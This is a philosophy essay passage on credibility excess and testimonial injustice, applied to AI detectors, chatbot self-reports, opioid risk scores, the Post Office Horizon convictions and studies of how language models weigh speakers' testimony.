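Even where AI makes work less reliable, the right discount for disclosed AI use is smaller than the full difference in reliability, because some people who say nothing have used AI too. Suppose reports are right 90% of the time when people write alone and 80% of the time when they use AI. Suppose also that half of all writers use AI, and half of those say so. The writers who say nothing are then right about 87% of the time, so a reader should rate the ones who disclose about 7 points lower. If she assumes that everyone else worked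 alone, she makes the gap 10 points and gives the silent writers a credibility excess. If AI made the reports more accurate, any discount for disclosing it would be a mistake.

### False accusations from detectors

According to Ober, trust falls further when someone else reveals the AI use, for instance with an AI detector (software that estimates whether a model wrote a text). A writer whom a detector wrongly flags could therefore lose the most trust without having used AI.

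The best-known evidence on who gets accused of using AI comes from a 2023 test of seven detectors by Weixin Liang and colleagues. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers, but rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors often treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. Detectors have changed since 2023, so these rates may not apply to current products.

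A difference like this changes how much a teacher should trust a flag. Suppose a model wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays in each of two groups, and a detector catches 90 of them in each. In the first group, it wrongly flags 2% of the 900 honest essays, so it accuses 18 honest writers and 83% of its flags are correct. In the second, it wrongly flags 20%, so it accuses 180 honest writers and only 33% of its flags are correct. A teacher who is 83% confident in every flag gives the detector a credibility excess of 50 percentage points in the second group, and gives an honest student's denial far too little credibility.

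The number of false accusations also depends on where someone sets the threshold. If a missed cheat costs *M* and a false accusation costs *F*, the total expected cost is lowest when the detector flags an essay whose probability of being AI-written is above:

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

A university that considers a missed cheat four times as bad as a false accusation would flag any work it thought more than 20% likely to involve cheating, and so would accuse some students who were probably honest.

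Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, criticise this way of designing systems, though they were writing about decisions such as loans and welfare. They argue that a system built mainly to avoid trusting dishonest people comes to depend on weak signals, which may have little to do with honesty. Its mistakes are also hard to notice. If staff already believe cheating is common, a large number of flags will look like proof that the detector works.

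### A model's reports about itself

Suppose the patient asks her chatbot whether it minds her questions, and it answers that it enjoys them. She might believe what it says about antibiotics and still dismiss that answer. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Gerol Petruzella argues that such dismissals have the same structure as testimonial injustice. People who treat a model as an informant on history or law reject its reports of feelings because of the kind of source they come from, without considering the particular report. Petruzella doesn't claim that this wrongs the model, and leaves open whether models have feelings.

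The main reply is that a model's training gives a specific reason for the discount. A model learns from a vast amount of text in which people say they enjoy conversations, and developers may also train it to talk about itself in a certain way. It might therefore write "I enjoy your questions" just as often whether or not it enjoys anything. If so, by Bayes' rule, the statement should not change the patient's belief.

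Petruzella answers that models also learned the date of the Battle of Hastings from human text, and nobody dismisses the date for that reason. But historians were writing about the same battle the model describes, whereas people who wrote about enjoyment were describing their own enjoyment, not the model's. Petruzella accepts that this is a strong objection, but points out that people believe one another's reports of pain without any outside record. A critic can reply that humans are biologically alike, and Petruzella then asks which similarities matter and whether a machine could share them.

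The training reply seems strong for reports that nobody can check, but it applies equally to denials. A model that writes "I have no feelings" may also be repeating what it learned, so anyone who accepts its denials while dismissing its claims to have feelings is inconsistent. Even sincere denials can be wrong. Petruzella cites people with depersonalisation disorder, who may say they lack a genuine inner life although they clearly still have experiences.

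The training reply is weaker where researchers can test a report. When a model says how unsure it is of its answers, they can check how often those answers are right. They have no such measure for reports of enjoyment, so nobody can yet show that dismissing those reports is a credibility deficit. Petruzella asks sceptics to specify in advance what evidence would change their minds. Those who rely on the training reply could name evidence that a model makes such reports more often when they are true.

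## Whether giving a source too much credibility wrongs anyone

The patient who believed her chatbot over her doctor made a mistake that could harm her health. She may also have treated the doctor unfairly, even if she trusted him as much as he deserved. Philosophers disagree about whether believing one source too much can wrong anybody, and nearly all of their debate is about people believing other people.

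### Why Fricker counts only deficits

For Fricker, the central kind of testimonial injustice is a credibility deficit caused by prejudice about someone's social identity, such as race or gender. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for raping a young white woman. Whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway, because some of its members find it almost impossible to trust a black man's word over hers.

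A credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice only if it comes from prejudice. In another of Fricker's examples, a philosopher looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his opinion on a question in ethics. He is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Her mistake was innocent, so she has done him no testimonial injustice.

In a 1998 paper, Fricker wrote as if a credibility excess could be an injustice too. Fricker withdrew this view in the 2007 book for two reasons. One is that overrating people doesn't normally insult them as knowers. Fricker imagines an overworked family doctor whose patients ask questions that need a specialist and believe the answers too readily. The doctor worries about misleading them, but they have shown no disrespect for what the doctor knows.

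Fricker's other reason is that credibility, unlike money or health care, doesn't have to be shared out. A hearer who believes everything her brother says about his job can still believe everything her sister says about hers. Fricker sees no problem of fair distribution if nobody goes short.

Fricker allows one possible exception. Someone whom everybody has overrated since childhood, perhaps because of his class and accent, may become too arrogant to learn from criticism. Fricker thinks such a person has probably suffered a kind of testimonial injustice, but only because many excesses have accumulated, none of which wrongs him enough to count as one by itself.

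### Whether credibility can run short

Fricker also calls Robinson's trial a "zero-sum contest" between his word and his accuser's, which fits badly with the claim that credibility isn't scarce. According to Dyck, David Coady thinks the claim is clearly wrong. He argues that nobody could give everyone full credibility all the time, that it would be irrational to try, and that people often compete for credibility.

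In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, Lackey makes the narrower claim that believing one person requires doubting another's credibility only in some disagreements. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, a hearer can think that one of them is mistaken and still regard both as credible. But suppose a woman says that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he says that they had consensual sex several times. One of them is almost certainly lying, so believing either means doubting the other's honesty.

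Both sides are partly right, because "credibility" can mean two things. It can mean a hearer's rating of a source, *c*, which isn't scarce, since she can rate any number of sources at 0.90. It can also mean her belief in what a source says, which is scarce when sources contradict each other, since the probabilities she gives a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Raising her rating of one speaker therefore lowers her belief in what a contradicting speaker says, even if her rating of that second speaker stays the same.

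Lackey's best example depends on this effect. The men in a research team rate their female colleagues accurately, but sexism leads them to rate themselves even higher, so they reject what the women tell them. Suppose a man and a woman are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about a question on which the other evidence favors neither answer. He correctly gives her a credibility of 0.90. The table shows what happens as he overrates himself.

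| Credibility he gives himself | His belief that she is right | Credibility for her that would have the same effect if he rated himself correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 32% | 0.81 |
| 0.97 | 22% | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.45 |

If he rates himself at 0.99, her word counts for no more than it would if he thought her slightly less reliable than a coin toss, even though he can sincerely say that he rates her highly.

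He doesn't break Fricker's rule that a hearer should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence, because he has done that for her. A defender of Fricker could extend the rule to his rating of himself, which he gets wrong. But that mistake would be about himself, so a definition based on deficits still wouldn't count her as its victim. Lackey instead proposes a "Wide Norm", which requires him to match his ratings of everyone relevant, including himself, to the evidence he has and should have, and to believe people accordingly.

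Lackey also compares credibility to a tax break. If every citizen is owed $10,000, and black citizens get that while white citizens get $20,000, the arrangement is unjust even though black citizens receive what they are owed. The comparison works well when people compete or contradict each other, because the credibility one person receives then affects what the other can do. When they don't, it is harder to say how the excess harms anyone, though Lackey would reply that a person's standing among her colleagues matters in itself.

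José Medina reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011). He agrees with Fricker that credibility isn't scarce but holds that it is always comparative. In his view, rating some people as especially believable means treating others as less so, and an excess is therefore an undeserved privilege that affects how fairly hearers treat everyone else.

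An experiment that Lackey cites fits this idea. White participants compared a white and a black college applicant, one with better school grades and the other with a better test score. The more prejudiced participants gave extra weight to whichever measure favoured the white applicant, so they could rank the black applicant second without having a low opinion of his results.

Not every excess seems to produce a deficit, since someone can overrate a weather forecaster whom nobody contradicts. Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, examines when excess and deficit occur together. The link is most plausible where one side's word counts directly against the other's. Jasmine Gonzales Rose argues in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice* that courts should consider both the excess that prosecution witnesses receive because of their race and the deficit that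 minority defendants suffer. Yap (2017), in *Credibility Excess and the Social Imaginary in Cases of Sexual Assault*, makes a similar case about perpetrators and victims.

Fricker has since conceded part of Coady's point. In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), she accepts that someone suffers an epistemic injustice if they get less than their fair share of a good such as education or expert advice. She keeps this "distributive" injustice separate from testimonial injustice, which still requires a hearer to misjudge a speaker unintentionally and out of prejudice.

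### Wronging the person who receives the excess

The replies so far concern people who lose out when someone else gets too much credibility. In *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, Davis (2016) argues that an excess can also wrong the person who receives it. In one example, a man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. When she says she doesn't work there, he answers that he knows, "but you're a woman!" In another, a professor leading a seminar discussion of an article about black men turns to the only black student, a woman, and asks about her experience.

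Both women get credit for knowledge they may not have. Davis argues that the people asking treat them as interchangeable with anyone else from their group, and calls the resulting harm "compulsory representation". The student can take part only as a spokesperson, so the class hasn't really included her as an individual. She may also become too anxious or angry to share what she does know.

These are convincing examples of a wrong, but the excess may not cause it. Davis also describes students who ask an Asian American classmate for help with algebra because of a stereotype. If she happens to be the best mathematician in the school, their rating of her may be exactly right, but they have still treated her as a sample of her group. If they had overrated her because of a misprinted exam result, they would have made a mistake about her without insulting her. The stereotype seems to cause the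 wrong, and the excess often accompanies it. Davis's examples still count against Fricker's view that a single excess never insults its recipient.

*False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice* (Lackey, 2020) describes a much graver harm to people who are given too much credibility. Since 1989, DNA evidence had cleared 367 people convicted in the United States, and 28% of those cases involved false confessions. Many false confessions follow very long interrogations. In one set of proven cases, the interrogations of known length averaged 16.3 hours.

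Juan Rivera, a 19-year-old former special education student, confessed to raping and murdering an 11-year-old girl after four days of questioning. Three juries convicted him, the last after DNA tests showed that semen from the scene wasn't his. He spent 19 years in prison before the state dropped the charges.

When police and jurors believe a man's coerced confession but not his later retraction, he receives first a credibility excess and then a credibility deficit. Lackey argues that believing the confession is a wrong in its own right, because the state treats him as a source of knowledge only when interrogators have overridden his ability to respond to reasons. She compares this to ancient Athens, where courts generally admitted slaves' testimony only if it was obtained under torture.

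Lackey's argument rests partly on the fact that courts let one confession outweigh a prisoner's hundreds or thousands of denials. But each repeated denial adds little evidence, because a guilty man would also keep denying the crime. The DNA and the conditions of the interrogation are much better grounds for doubting the confession.

One could also describe most of what happened to Rivera as a deficit, since nobody believed his retraction. Fricker's account would then cover his case if the jurors were prejudiced about his identity. Lackey thinks Fricker's idea of identity is too narrow, and would expand it to include being a "suspect" or a "prisoner". But a deficit alone doesn't explain why it was degrading for the state to prefer the words its own officers had forced out of him.

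### Injustice with exactly the right credibility

Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that someone can be wronged as a knower without any credibility excess or deficit. Luzzi imagines a society in which most people accept what members of a minority say but deny that they ever know it. Selma, who belongs to the minority, tells Hosni that there is a barn in the field by the petrol station. He believes her as firmly as he would believe anyone. But he dogmatically holds a false theory that a divine being interferes with her beliefs, so that they are true and justified but never amount to knowledge.

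In a more realistic version, Hosni accepts that Selma is right but assumes that she has no good reasons for her belief. Luzzi suggests that this could account for "mansplaining", in which a man explains to a woman why something she has just said is true.

As Luzzi acknowledges, whether these cases refute Fricker depends on how credibility is defined. If giving someone full credibility includes regarding her as knowing what she says, Selma has suffered a deficit. If credibility is only *c*, Hosni's rating of her matches her *r*, yet he still fails to respect her. On that definition, correcting everyone's ratings would not remove every injustice.

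### A community that overrates some of its members

The examples so far involve one hearer and one or two speakers. Dyck's simulation follows a whole research community, and is meant to show that an excess can be unjust even when nobody suffers a deficit. It adapts a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who pictured doctors choosing between two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works more often, but the doctors know only that it is either better or worse than the old one by a certain margin, ε. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that it is better. The simulation then repeats three steps:

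1. Each doctor gives a fixed number of patients whichever treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She reports every result to the whole community. Each report has an 85% chance of being correct (*r* = 0.85). Otherwise she reports a success as a failure, or the reverse.
3. Everyone uses Bayes' rule to update their confidence in the new treatment.

The community succeeds when every doctor is more than 99% confident in the new treatment. It fails if they all go back to the old one, because then nobody produces more evidence about the new one.

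Dyck divides the doctors into two equally reliable groups, one dominant and one marginalised. Marginalised doctors correctly give everyone a credibility of 0.85. Dominant doctors give marginalised colleagues 0.85 too, but give themselves and one another 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 1, depending on the run. Dyck ran the simulation 100,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 12, 24 or 48 doctors.

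Overrating a colleague makes a dominant doctor react too strongly to her reports. A doctor who gives a colleague credibility *c* expects her to report success with the new treatment at a rate of

0.5 + (2*c* − 1)ε

if it is better, and 0.5 − (2*c* − 1)ε if it is worse. Suppose ε is 0.1. With *c* at 0.85, these rates are 57% and 43%, so a doctor who starts at 50% confidence needs 17 more reported successes than failures to pass 99%. With *c* at 1, the rates are 60% and 40%, and she needs only 12. The same overreaction hurts her when results are unlucky. If she is 80% confident in the new treatment, she will give it up after four more reported failures than successes, when she should have waited for a fifth.

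As dominant doctors overrated one another more, the community reached the right answer less often, but faster on average when it did. Both effects were stronger when the dominant group made up more of the community. In successful runs, dominant doctors passed 99% confidence sooner than marginalised ones, and the gap widened as the credibility excess grew. Marginalised doctors did not get consistently faster or slower. The excess therefore made the whole community less accurate, while the gain in speed went mainly to the dominant group, and Dyck concludes that the excess is an epistemic injustice.

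The result depends on the assumption that only dominant doctors overrate their own group. The gap between the groups would vanish if everyone overrated everyone equally. Dyck supports this assumption with data from implicit bias tests, in which white Americans on average favour their own group and black Americans show little bias either way. The result also depends on all the doctors seeing every report and on the marginalised group making up no more than half of the community. Dyck accepts that the advantage might shrink or disappear if the dominant group were smaller or the excess more extreme.

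The speed comparison also leaves out every run that ended in failure, which makes the dominant group look better off than it is. Even in successful runs, it is doubtful that being 99% sure sooner is a benefit. Dominant doctors happen to be right in those runs, but they are more confident than the reports justify, while marginalised doctors are only as confident as the reports justify. By Fricker's standard of matching belief to evidence, marginalised doctors are therefore no worse off. They would be worse off if early confidence brought publications or promotions, but the simulation doesn't include these.

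The loss of accuracy is a clearer harm. Marginalised doctors rate everyone correctly, but their colleagues' mistake still leads them to settle on the worse treatment more often. It is harder to say whether this is an injustice or only bad luck, since the doctors who cause the harm suffer it too.

### Who is wronged when the source is a machine

Overrating a chatbot probably doesn't wrong the chatbot. Other people ignore the individuality of Davis's spokesperson, and interrogators overrode Rivera's capacity to respond to reasons. There is little reason to think a chatbot has interests that either treatment would harm. The remaining candidates are the hearer who is misled and the people whose word is given less weight than the chatbot's.

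Most of these accounts are about wrongs to speakers, so they explain little about how a hearer might be wronged. Coady's account of distributive injustice applies better to hearers and doesn't require prejudice. If richer patients see specialists while poorer ones have only a chatbot that sounds more confident than it should, the poorer patients get less than their fair share of expert advice. But this account wouldn't cover a chatbot that misled both rich and poor patients.

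If the company had deliberately made the chatbot sound certain when it wasn't, the company would have wronged her in a different way. Fricker treats deliberately manipulating whom people believe as a separate wrong from testimonial injustice, because the manipulator doesn't misjudge anyone.

Dyck's mechanism could also harm people who never overrate a machine. Doctors who trust a model's analysis of early results too much might abandon a good treatment, depriving their more careful colleagues of the evidence that further use would have produced. This requires only that *c* be greater than *r*, for any reason. But Dyck simulated people whose reporting errors were independent, whereas doctors who rely on the same model would all get the same errors from it.

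The doctor in the antibiotic example is the clearest candidate for someone wronged by excess credibility given to a machine. If the patient rates both sources accurately, she should be 77% confident that he is right. If she rates him accurately but rates the chatbot at 0.97, her confidence that he is right drops to 37%.

Fricker's account doesn't count this as testimonial injustice, since the doctor has suffered no deficit and she has no prejudice about his identity. Neither do Luzzi's and Davis's, because both require prejudice about a social group. Medina's comparative view fits the doctor's case well enough, but it explains injustice by social patterns that privilege some groups over others, and it is unclear whether people and machines are groups in that sense. Coady's point about scarcity applies directly, because she can't believe both answers, but showing that the doctor got less than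 he was owed would still require an account of fair shares.

Lackey's account fits best, although it also requires prejudice. Lackey understands prejudice as a failure to respond properly to evidence, which need not concern race or gender. One of Lackey's examples is Audrey Edmunds, a carer convicted in 1996 after a baby in her care died. Medical experts testified that three symptoms could only have come from someone shaking the baby, but later research found other possible causes. Lackey argues that courts in such cases overrated the experts simply because they were experts. Someone who believes software over people because "computers don't make mistakes", and ignores evidence of the software's mistakes, seems prejudiced in much the same way.

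When people give too much credibility to a computer that contradicts a person, that person can lose the standing that Lackey's argument is meant to protect. This can happen even though, according to Lackey, questions of justice don't arise when people judge most non-persons, such as coffee cups.

A patient who overrated the chatbot only because the company had updated it without telling users would not have shown prejudice, even in Lackey's sense. Her innocent mistake would have put her doctor at a disadvantage, though the company might still owe both of them an explanation.

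Hearers may owe most speakers nothing. Ishani Maitra, whose view Lackey (2017) discusses in *Norms of Credibility*, thinks a hearer has to match credibility to the evidence only for people she has a special relationship with, such as friends, family and professionals. On this view, the patient would owe this to her doctor, but not to a stranger who gave her the right answer on a health forum. Lackey replies that a reader who ignores a scientist's paper because the scientist is a woman wrongs her, even if they have never met and she never finds out.

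Fricker's original account becomes relevant again when people's identity affects whether they are believed over a machine. Suppose a clinic's software wrongly marks two patients as low priority, and both object. If the staff correct the record for the patient who sounds educated but trust the software over the patient with a foreign accent, the second patient has suffered a credibility deficit because of prejudice, even though the software treated both patients alike.

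## People disbelieved because a machine was believed

Suppose a clinic's software marks a patient's complaint as low priority, and she tells the receptionist that the software is wrong. The receptionist can't examine her and knows that she would like an earlier appointment. The software has no stake in the appointment, so its output can look neutral, and the patient has to prove that it is wrong. To do that, she would need to know what information the software used, how it weighed it and how often it makes mistakes. She probably can't find out, and the clinic may not know either.

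A source with no motives can still be wrong, even though it can't lie. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) argue in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* that testimonial injustice through an algorithm "requires a credibility excess assigned to the algorithm", because people have to believe the algorithm over the person it discredits.

Overrating a machine explains many cases in which people are wrongly disbelieved, but it doesn't seem to explain all of them. Suppose medical software is right about 90% of complaints and patients are right about 80%, their mistakes are independent, and the staff know both figures. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the software is right 69% of the time, so the staff side with it. They haven't overrated the software, yet they disbelieve a patient who is right in 31% of these disputes. If they wrong that patient, they do so by giving her no way to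 reopen the question.

One of Kay and colleagues' own examples involves no algorithmic output that people could overrate. A candidate for the US Congress falsely claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. Anyone who believed the claim would have dismissed real footage because AI could have produced something like it.

### Opioid risk scores

US states run monitoring programmes that record who has received opioids and other controlled drugs. These began in the 1990s as plain databases, but many now include Bamboo Health's NarxCare, which turns a patient's records into three-digit risk scores. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Amirault told a nurse practitioner at an Indiana hospital that she was in severe pain. Amirault, who had never heard of the score, recalls the answer as "Your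 Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses a similar case. In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell, telling her she might not realise how high her risk scores were. Pharmacies then refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but her scores counted for more than her word.

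Pozzi's explanation starts from Fricker's idea that hearers rarely have time to investigate a speaker, so they look for markers of trustworthiness, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. A doctor hardly needs a marker when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but with chronic pain the patient's report may be the only evidence. Pozzi argues that doctors then use the risk score as the marker.

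This treats the score as a test of honesty, when it estimates the risk that someone will misuse opioids or overdose. A patient at any level of risk could be telling the truth about her pain or exaggerating it.

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) lists some of the information that reportedly goes into the score, including how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many specialists and prescribers she has seen, how she pays, and whether she has a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. The list comes from a law review article, *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022), which reports that the company admits collecting court records and trauma histories to refine its algorithms. The company keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each item affects a given patient's score.

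Several of these items have innocent explanations. People in rural areas travel further, and people with serious illnesses see more doctors. If the score counts the doctors a patient consults, she could raise it further by looking for one who will believe her.

### How often a high score is right

*Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring* (2025) tried to check the score by rebuilding it from the technical specifications and applying it to prescription-monitoring records and insurance claims. The reported benchmark for precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the problem, was 0.75. The rebuilt models reached only 0.01 to 0.32, even with social and economic data added. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases caught, was 0.02 to 0.39, against a benchmark of 0.65.

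The reconstruction may differ from the company's product, which may contain something that the specifications leave out. But one would expect low precision for a rare problem. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, 2 to 4% of US adults and adolescents have an opioid addiction. The entry quotes the economist Angela Kilby, who compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack.

Suppose 30 in 1,000 patients misuse opioids, and a score flags 24 of them along with 10% of the other 970. It flags 97 people who don't misuse opioids, so only 24 of its 121 flags, or 20%, are correct. For 75% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 8 of the 970. A doctor who expects 75% to be correct would give each flag a credibility excess of 55 percentage points. A patient's denial can't do much to correct this, because people who misuse opioids usually deny it too.

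Pozzi objects more generally to judging an individual by correlations across a population. That objection seems too broad, since doctors do this whenever they consider a patient's age or family history. A weak correlation becomes a problem when doctors treat it as a strong one, especially when nobody outside the company can check its strength.

Doctors also misjudge pain without any software. Pozzi cites research showing that they often underestimate women's pain and undertreat black patients. An accurate score might therefore help a patient whom a prejudiced doctor would otherwise disbelieve. Pozzi accepts that human judgements can be just as biased, but points out that an unbiased colleague may notice one doctor's prejudice. When every doctor and pharmacist sees the same score, a second opinion is less likely to correct it, a situation Pozzi calls a "contestability vacuum".

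How much doctors rely on the score is less clear. The company tells them not to use it as the sole reason for refusing a drug. In a study that Pozzi cites, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying monitoring profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. But a profile can include an ordinary prescription history, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of an algorithm.

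Some refusals may have little to do with belief. The authorities can take legal action against doctors they consider overprescribers, so a doctor might believe the patient, doubt the score and still refuse to prescribe the drug.

It is also debatable whether a doctor who sincerely trusts a bad score commits testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, which requires prejudice. She may simply be mistaken, like the philosopher in Fricker's example who misjudged an academic because of a misleading web page. Pozzi's best answer is that the prejudice can come from the data. If criminal history raises the score, the score will count against racial minorities whom police watch more closely, even when the doctor is not prejudiced herself.

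### The Post Office prosecutions

The best-known British case involved Horizon, which was accounting software, not AI. The Post Office used it in branches run by subpostmasters, and faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. In the previous 11 years there had been only 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions from 1999 onwards.

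The rise from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50 was a reason to doubt the software. Better detection of theft could have explained some of the increase, but it would have been odd for so many subpostmasters to turn dishonest soon after getting a new computer system. A court that heard one case at a time could easily miss the pattern.

Even software that is nearly always right can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce accounts every month, and the software reports a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 1,000. (These aren't Horizon's real figures.) That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 40, it causes only a quarter of the reported shortfalls, even though 99.9% of the accounts contain no false shortfall. A court that assumes the software works correctly would attribute all 160 shortfalls to theft.

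English law encouraged this assumption. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had originally required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate.

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, was reviewing this rule. The Law Gazette reports that the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000.

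Something other than the letter may have persuaded the Commission. Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* explains that courts already presumed that devices such as speedometers and traffic lights worked, and that the Commission saw no reason to treat computers differently. The Commission also gave weight to a 1991 remark by Professor Colin Tapper that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or came from the data entered. Horizon showed the weakness in this reasoning, because its false shortfalls were easy to see but looked like theft.

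Since the repeal, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, notes that courts also presume that a contract is genuine, and that they couldn't function without such presumptions. In Green's view, a presumption causes trouble when it is unrealistic or when nobody could realistically disprove it.

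Critics think the computer presumption fails on both counts. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has long campaigned for reform, denies that it reflects expert opinion. He says in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that computer scientists don't presume that all software processes are reliable. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* says that the threshold for disproving the presumption is low in principle. Once a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to do that, and the Post Office was much better placed to obtain it.

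### Whether the presumption was to blame

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. But in a statement quoted by BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, the ministry attributed the Post Office cases to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. It argued that changing the presumption wouldn't protect people when a party misleads the court.

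Sam De Silva of BCS said that most of the cases would very probably have ended differently if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable. He also doubted that people without technical training could have shown that the system was wrong, since even IT professionals would have found it difficult.

The ministry is right that a prosecutor willing to hide faults could also give false assurances under a stricter rule. But under the presumption, a prosecutor benefits from disclosing nothing, because the court assumes that the software works. If the prosecution had to show that the software was reliable, missing records would weaken its case. The stricter rule would therefore probably have prevented some convictions, though De Silva's claim that it would have prevented most of them is hard to verify.

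Restoring section 69 as it was would create other difficulties, because it could now cover every text message and social media post. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, including accounts, AI outputs and the results of fraud or plagiarism detectors. The reform would leave out evidence that a device merely captures, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. De Silva told the Law Gazette that this distinction may be hard to draw, since even simple devices may contain software. Probable Futures, an academic submission, instead proposed three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

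The House of Lords debated the issue on 11 February 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti that would require prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* later reported minister Lord Stockwood as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

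The presumption fits language models even less well than accounting software, because a model can work exactly as built and still write something false. A court would need to know how often the model is right about the kind of question at issue.

### When a model decides whom to believe

In the opioid and Post Office cases, people chose whether to believe a machine or a person. A model can also favour one person's account over another's, for example when it summarises a dispute or grades witness statements. The user then receives the model's conclusion and may never see the original accounts.

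In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) ran three studies of how six models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony. Two of the studies reused experiments originally run on people. The models were two Claude models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

One study attributed vague New Age statements to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People rated the physicist more credible, at 4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Guan gave the same test to AI models, with each model answering both as itself and in the role of the original participants, for 12 comparisons in all. The models rated the spiritual leader more credible in ten comparisons, and the other two were ties. When Guan rewrote the statements with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", the models rated the physicist more credible in ten of the 12. The new statements were just as meaningless,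 so the models seem to have rated speakers as more credible when they sounded the way their profession is expected to sound.

In another study, people's confidence fell by 0.61 points for a religious belief and 1.13 points for a scientific one when a trusted expert called the mechanism behind it "a mystery". When models played the same people, confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for the scientific beliefs but hardly changed for the religious ones.

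In the third study, the models were told that two people in a fictional village had forecast the river level for 20 weeks, and that one had been right 18 times and the other 10. One of them then endorsed either a natural or a spiritual explanation for a local event, such as goat pens or spirits from a burial ground as the cause of a summer fever. The table shows how much higher the models rated a claim, on a belief scale from 0 to 100, when it came from the better forecaster.

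| Model | New river forecasts | Natural explanations | Spiritual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Five models treated skill at forecasting as a reason to believe someone about goat pens but not about spirits. This may be because they assigned spirits a very low probability to begin with, so a good record could change little. To test this, Guan also asked them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. The difference disappeared for Qwen but remained for the other four.

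None of this by itself shows a credibility deficit, because there are no true answers about the village and a river forecaster may know nothing about spirits. More worryingly, when the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave the same record less weight on natural explanations, by roughly 5 to 18 points.

This discount can be defended, since someone can predict a river well and still be a poor judge of causes. But a model that applied it broadly might doubt a patient's accurate account of her symptoms because she also mentioned a spirit. Guan's models only gave numerical ratings, so it is unknown whether they would do this in a summary or in medical advice.

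### A model on the jury

*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2020 experiment by Brandon Garrett and colleagues with GPT-4o in place of human mock jurors. In the mock case, a masked robber fired a shot into a shop floor. Two days later, police found a handgun in the defendant's car, and an examiner compared its bullets with the one from the shop. The researchers varied how the examiner worded the conclusion and collected 5,600 verdicts.

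GPT-4o convicted in 9.4% of its responses, while the figure for people was 50.4%. When the examiner called the comparison inconclusive, GPT-4o never convicted, but 21% of people did. Pompedda and colleagues see this as an advantage over human jurors.

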